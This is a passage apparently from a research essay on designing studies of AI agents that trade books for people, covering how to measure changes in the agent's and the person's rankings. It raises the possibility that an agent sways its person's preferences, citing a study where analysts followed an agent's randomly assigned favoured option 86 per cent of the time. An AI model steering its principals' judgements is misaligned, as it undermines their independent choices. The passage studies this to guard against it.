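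Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The people and their books stayed the same, so what people wanted to read does not explain the differences between the re-runs. The models may have differed in bargaining skill or in what they concluded about the same person, and only the agents' rankings could distinguish these explanations.

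### Ranking the books twice

A study of whether trading changes an agent's preferences therefore has to measure the agent's ranking before and after the trade, as well as the person's. Suppose an agent agrees with its person on 27 of the 45 pairs before trading and 25 afterwards. A researcher who checked only afterwards would find 20 mismatches and might attribute all of them to the trading, though there were already 18 before it. Atif and colleagues' simulated people posed the same problem.

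The researcher has to compare the agent's rankings from before and after the trading, because counting matches with the person can miss changes. An agent might correct five pairs during the trading and get five others wrong, which would leave the total at 27 even though it had reversed ten pairs.

Some of those reversals could be sensible. If another agent mentions that a long novel is very funny, and the person said they liked comedy, the novel should move up the list. This is new information about the book, like the safety tests in the car buyer's case, so the study would again need a copy of the agent that reads the same descriptions without trading. It would also help to have the agent both predict the person's ranking and choose a book for them, since its choices might not follow its predictions.

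The first measurement would also pick up any preference the person deliberately gave the agent, such as a surrogate goal. The second might reveal effects of the bargaining itself, such as the agent starting to treat a flexible wish as a fixed demand or an opening price as a guide to value.

The person's ranking can change too. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly selected which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They were making professional judgements rather than choosing something to read, and they may have treated the agent's advice as evidence. But someone whose agent praises the book it got for them may be just as easy to persuade. The person should therefore rank the books before the agent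 reports back. Otherwise, the two rankings may agree because the agent changed the person's mind.
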